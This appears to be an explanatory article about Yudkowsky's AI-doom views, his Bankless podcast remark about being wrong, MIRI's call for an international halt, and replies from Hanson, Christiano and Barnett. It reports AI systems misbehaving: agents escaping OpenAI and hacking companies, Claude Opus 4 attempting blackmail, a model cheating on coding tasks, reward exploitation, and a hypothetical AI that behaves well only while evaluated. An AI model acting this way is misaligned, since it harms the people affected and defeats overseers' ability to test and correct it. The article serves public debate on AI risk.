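By 2025 MIRI was describing the halt with more confidence. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger that Yudkowsky helped write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) stated that catastrophe "can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response". That September, Yudkowsky and Soares also called for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's prediction is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, and they wanted readers to make sure that nobody did.

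In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They reported alarming events, including AI agents that got out of OpenAI onto the internet and hacked other companies. But they also noted that a congressman had held up the book in Congress, and they asked for "all hands on deck". They were still trying to win people over, which would make little sense if Yudkowsky now thought public support was useless.

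### Whether a halt replaces the remark

This was partly a reversal, since he had dismissed political solutions on Bankless and has since put most of his public effort into a halt that only governments could bring about. But he had been criticising people who wanted to stop some bad actor. The halt he proposed in TIME would apply to everybody, because he still believed that nobody could build a superintelligence safely. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. The halt would not solve alignment, but it would give somebody time to find the technical solution he had wanted all along.

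The call for a halt is therefore consistent with the remark. He now has a strategy that he believes would work if governments adopted it. When he proposed it, however, he did not expect them to, so a good outcome still required him to be wrong about something. But a different kind of error might now save people. In 2021 he was waiting for a miracle that would make alignment possible. In TIME he wrote that if governments agreed to the ban, he and his partner would tell each other "that a miracle happened". Governments could agree to it even if he is right about all the technical questions, provided he is wrong about what they are willing to do. By his own account, he may already have been wrong about the public.

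## How listeners and critics used the remark

The hosts, Adams and Hoffman, were the first to react publicly to Yudkowsky's answers. After the interview, they recorded a warning and put it at the start of the episode. Adams told people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said he was "leaving this episode shaken" and wanted to refute some of what he had heard, but admitted that he didn't know enough to disagree with any of it. He valued Yudkowsky's honesty as a patient might value a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness.

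Hoffman said they had planned an agenda, as they do for every episode, but dropped it because nothing else on it seemed to matter. They had meant to finish with cryptocurrency, the metaverse and AI. Hoffman took the news more calmly than Adams did, and at the follow-up session he passed on a listener's explanation that Adams had children and he didn't. The day after the episode, the hosts released Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), a half-hour conversation of a kind they normally keep for subscribers, commenting, "The fate of humanity might depend on it."

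Other early listeners were upset too. According to the *Transcript* of the follow-up session, 0xLucas, who advertised a Bankless collectible there, was having a "mini existential crisis". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the interview would leave people "extremely alarmed, depressed, angry" and troubled for days. The commenter was angry mainly at the AI industry and at the effective altruism movement's naive trust in it.

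These listeners and critics all reacted to the episode as a whole, and none of them singled out "It looks like me being wrong". The collectible that Bankless offered in February 2023 didn't feature the remark either. Bankless sold it in an edition of 100, promised a tenth of the proceeds to MIRI, and based the artwork on a passage from a few minutes later, which begins "Nobody knows how to create any good AIs at all." The sales text summed up Yudkowsky's view as "we're already too late. Humanity is doomed", which leaves out that he had allowed for being wrong.

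The remark does not seem to have been famous at first, and few people appear to have quoted it since. Pope attacked the passage at length but did not quote the remark itself. A Big Think writer who later recommended Yudkowsky to readers picked out a line about keeping a superintelligence in a box, and added, "I don't share his certainty that we're doomed."

Something close to the popular paraphrase appears on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money. In the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on the reason for that outcome. One answer is that Yudkowsky has a wrong model of the world and that "fortunately all of his mistakes have failed to cancel out". Traders put this answer at 12%, but that is not their probability that he is wrong, because several other answers would also require an error on his part. One of these, at 8%, is that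 human values are simple enough for a partly aligned AI to pick up. The prices deserve little trust, since the two leading answers both promote the ideas of a user called Krantz.

### The charge of doomerism

At the follow-up session, Adams reported that people were dismissing the interview as "doomerism" and the worry about AI as the latest death cult. They argued that every generation thinks it is the last, and that earlier ones had expected nuclear war or a pandemic to kill everyone.

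Yudkowsky replied that somebody who knew nothing about nuclear weapons or AI, except that people had said each would destroy the world, could not tell the two claims apart. He used Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating how likely something is from a few past cases, to work out what such a person should believe. If the thing has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the estimate for the next case is

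(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Someone who estimates the risk of AI destroying the world by counting past false alarms would count nuclear weapons as one and get 1/3. More false alarms lower the estimate, and after eight it is 10%. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning was a trap, because it could equally have led someone to dismiss the danger of nuclear weapons on the grounds that a neighbour once said the sky was falling. To judge that danger better, they would have to learn how the weapons work and why no country gains by using a few of them. For AI, they would have to find out what happens when systems pass a certain level of ability, which they could not do "by psychoanalyzing the people talking about it".

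This is a good answer to people who attribute Yudkowsky's pessimism to his psychology, but a weaker one to people who check his forecasts, because a poor record is a reason to trust the next forecast less. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published before the podcast, makes the second kind of criticism. It reports an impression, drawn from his old papers and mailing-list posts, that at each stage of his career he had built his work around some dramatic belief about technology. The older beliefs had turned out to be wrong, and those still unresolved looked overconfident. Yudkowsky objected to judging what he wrote at nineteen, in 1999, by forecasting standards he had not yet taught anyone. He also gave his younger self some credit for being wrong plainly enough to notice.

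Pope's complaint in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* was about the optimists. He mentioned seeing people say that optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. He cited Robin Hanson, who thinks this often happens to small groups with counterintuitive beliefs, because outsiders don't bother to learn the language the group develops and so argue only that its conclusion is implausible. The charge of doomerism fits that description well.

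### Hanson and Christiano

Near the end of the podcast, Adams said a patient with such a diagnosis might consult other doctors, and asked whom to see. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as the person who disagreed with him and held "a coherent technical view". He thought others in the field who disagreed were probably, to some extent, repeating misunderstandings of Christiano. He also suggested Hanson, his old debate opponent.

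Robin Hanson appeared eight weeks later in the Bankless episode *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), subtitled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". Podcast apps listed it as *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. Hanson thought a civil war among many AIs was more likely than domination by a single superintelligence, and he considered AI regulation a greater threat than AI itself.

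Yudkowsky expects the first very powerful AI to kill everybody before anyone can make a good one. That step in his argument fails if there are many AIs of similar strength, but competition among them would not by itself protect people. Yudkowsky had already told Adams that good AIs could not hold off the bad ones, since nobody knew how to make a good one. A war among several AIs indifferent to people might be as deadly as a victory by one of them. Hanson therefore needs some further reason to think that people would survive.

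One comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in AI ability) put Hanson's estimated chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. But readers also noted that the two men define doom differently. Yudkowsky would count even Hanson's optimistic future as doom, while some people are happy with a future in which AIs replace humans and conquer the stars. Hanson could therefore be right about what will happen, and Yudkowsky would still not call the outcome good. Yudkowsky isn't attached to the present human body, though, and described his happy future as "beings of light having lots of fun".

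Christiano had set out his main disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022, before the podcast. He expects AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky does, which would give people a better chance of surviving their mistakes. He also thinks evolution is a poor model for AI training and that selective breeding is a better one. Evolution was not directed at producing humans with any particular character, but a breeder can select for friendliness in every generation. Christiano thought that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran such a programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book complained that they had no response to this argument, although Yudkowsky had called Christiano's list of disagreements as a whole a solid contribution.

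Christiano is much less optimistic than Hanson, and supposed a 20% chance of doom in his comment on log odds. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which draws on Christiano's work, takes a similar position. It argues that Yudkowsky's case for a chance of doom above 98% "does not stand up to scrutiny", and raises the concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible. Someone who agrees with either can think Yudkowsky is wrong and still be very worried about AI.

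### What would show that he is wrong

When Yudkowsky answered the charge of doomerism, he called his view "a falsifiable hypothesis" and added that if nobody falsifies it, everyone is dead. His view would be false if people built a superintelligence by anything like present methods and survived. But people can run that test only once, and if he is right, nobody will survive to learn the result. If governments adopt the halt he wants, the test won't happen.

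Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company called Mechanize, say a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they complain that the two men didn't foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then argued that their theory had been compatible with all this from the start. They think friendly chatbots could logically have hidden motives, just as a coworker's homemade cookies could be poisoned, but that nobody should believe either without specific evidence.

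Barnett and colleagues found six pieces of evidence in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, an earlier Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares regard such cases as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and distinctly human, since Hitler was a person. A LessWrong reader who shared some of their doubts made the seemingly stronger point that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of this had happened.

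Under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, another commenter denied that MIRI deserved credit for predicting such failures, because researchers had seen AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards before MIRI existed. The commenter cited a 1998 paper in which an AI riding a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal but received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Such results don't support Yudkowsky's theory over a rival that also predicts them.

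Part of his side's reply is in the appendix itself, on the page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives only happen to make it helpful under typical conditions. The difference would show only in unusual cases, so millions of pleasant conversations are little evidence of which kind an AI is. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2024 in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, with a parable about a Ponzi scheme. The scheme's spokesperson tells people to ignore elaborate theories and look at the record, in which every investor got back 144% of their money after two years. But a Ponzi scheme can have an excellent record until it collapses, and an investor needs a theory of where the money comes from to foresee the collapse.

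The cookie and Ponzi scheme examples are persuasive because people have met plenty of harmless coworkers and heard of plenty of financial frauds. They already know whether to be suspicious in those cases, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

Good behaviour by today's AI systems should still count as evidence against Yudkowsky's view, and its strength depends on how strongly each theory predicted that behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 98% sure of Yudkowsky's view, and that under the rival view there was a 95% chance that AI systems would behave about as well as they now do. If the chance under Yudkowsky's view was 80%, their confidence should fall only slightly, to 97.6%. If it was 20%, their confidence should fall to 91%. Critics complain that Yudkowsky seldom gives such figures in advance. Christiano said that when the two tried to arrange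 bets, they got stuck because Yudkowsky wasn't giving probabilities for measurable quantities.

Yudkowsky has made at least one prediction that could fail before any human extinction. On the podcast he said superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. If weaker AIs did kill a million people first, he would have been wrong about how little warning there would be, but that would not be the good outcome he described. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* concerns a better outcome. Traders bet on whether he will admit that he was wrong if advanced AI earns a larger share of world output than human workers do and some people are still alive up to two years later. They put the chance at 46%. He could reply that AI systems might do most of the world's paid work without being superintelligent.

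Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). A reader of *Foyle's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, used an AI to pull quotations from the transcript. In them, Yudkowsky says "I'd love to be wrong" and that he has tried to arrange things so that he could admit a mistake at any moment without losing his livelihood, though he did not think the time had come to do so.

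### How far today's systems can test his view

Barnett and colleagues think people can learn whether developers can make AI safe without waiting for a superintelligence. They argue that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, although the company never discovered a key solution to alignment. It released the models, saw what went wrong and patched it in later versions. A LessWrong reader drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that systems still misbehave in ways their developers didn't expect, even though alignment is easier now than it will be later.

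On their book's anniversary in 2026, Yudkowsky and his co-authors reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped. The escape can also be read both ways. A pessimist can say a leading developer failed to contain its own systems, while an optimist can say those systems were weak enough for people to survive the mistake and learn from it.

Such results only partly test his view, because they come from systems that people can still correct, while his main prediction is about an AI that could defeat humanity if it tried. They are evidence about whether developers get the behaviour they train for and whether their repairs hold up as the systems improve. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between systems people can correct and an AI that could defeat humanity. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but still can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through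 many such intermediate stages, at which people can spot problems and adjust. If they are right, tests on each generation should reveal a good deal about the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think slow progress would help much. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing more slowly would make dragons safer.

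Another LessWrong reader described how tests on weaker systems could mislead people. An AI might not consider rebelling until it was sure that nobody was evaluating it and that it would succeed. Developers would think it was safe and might let it help align its successors.
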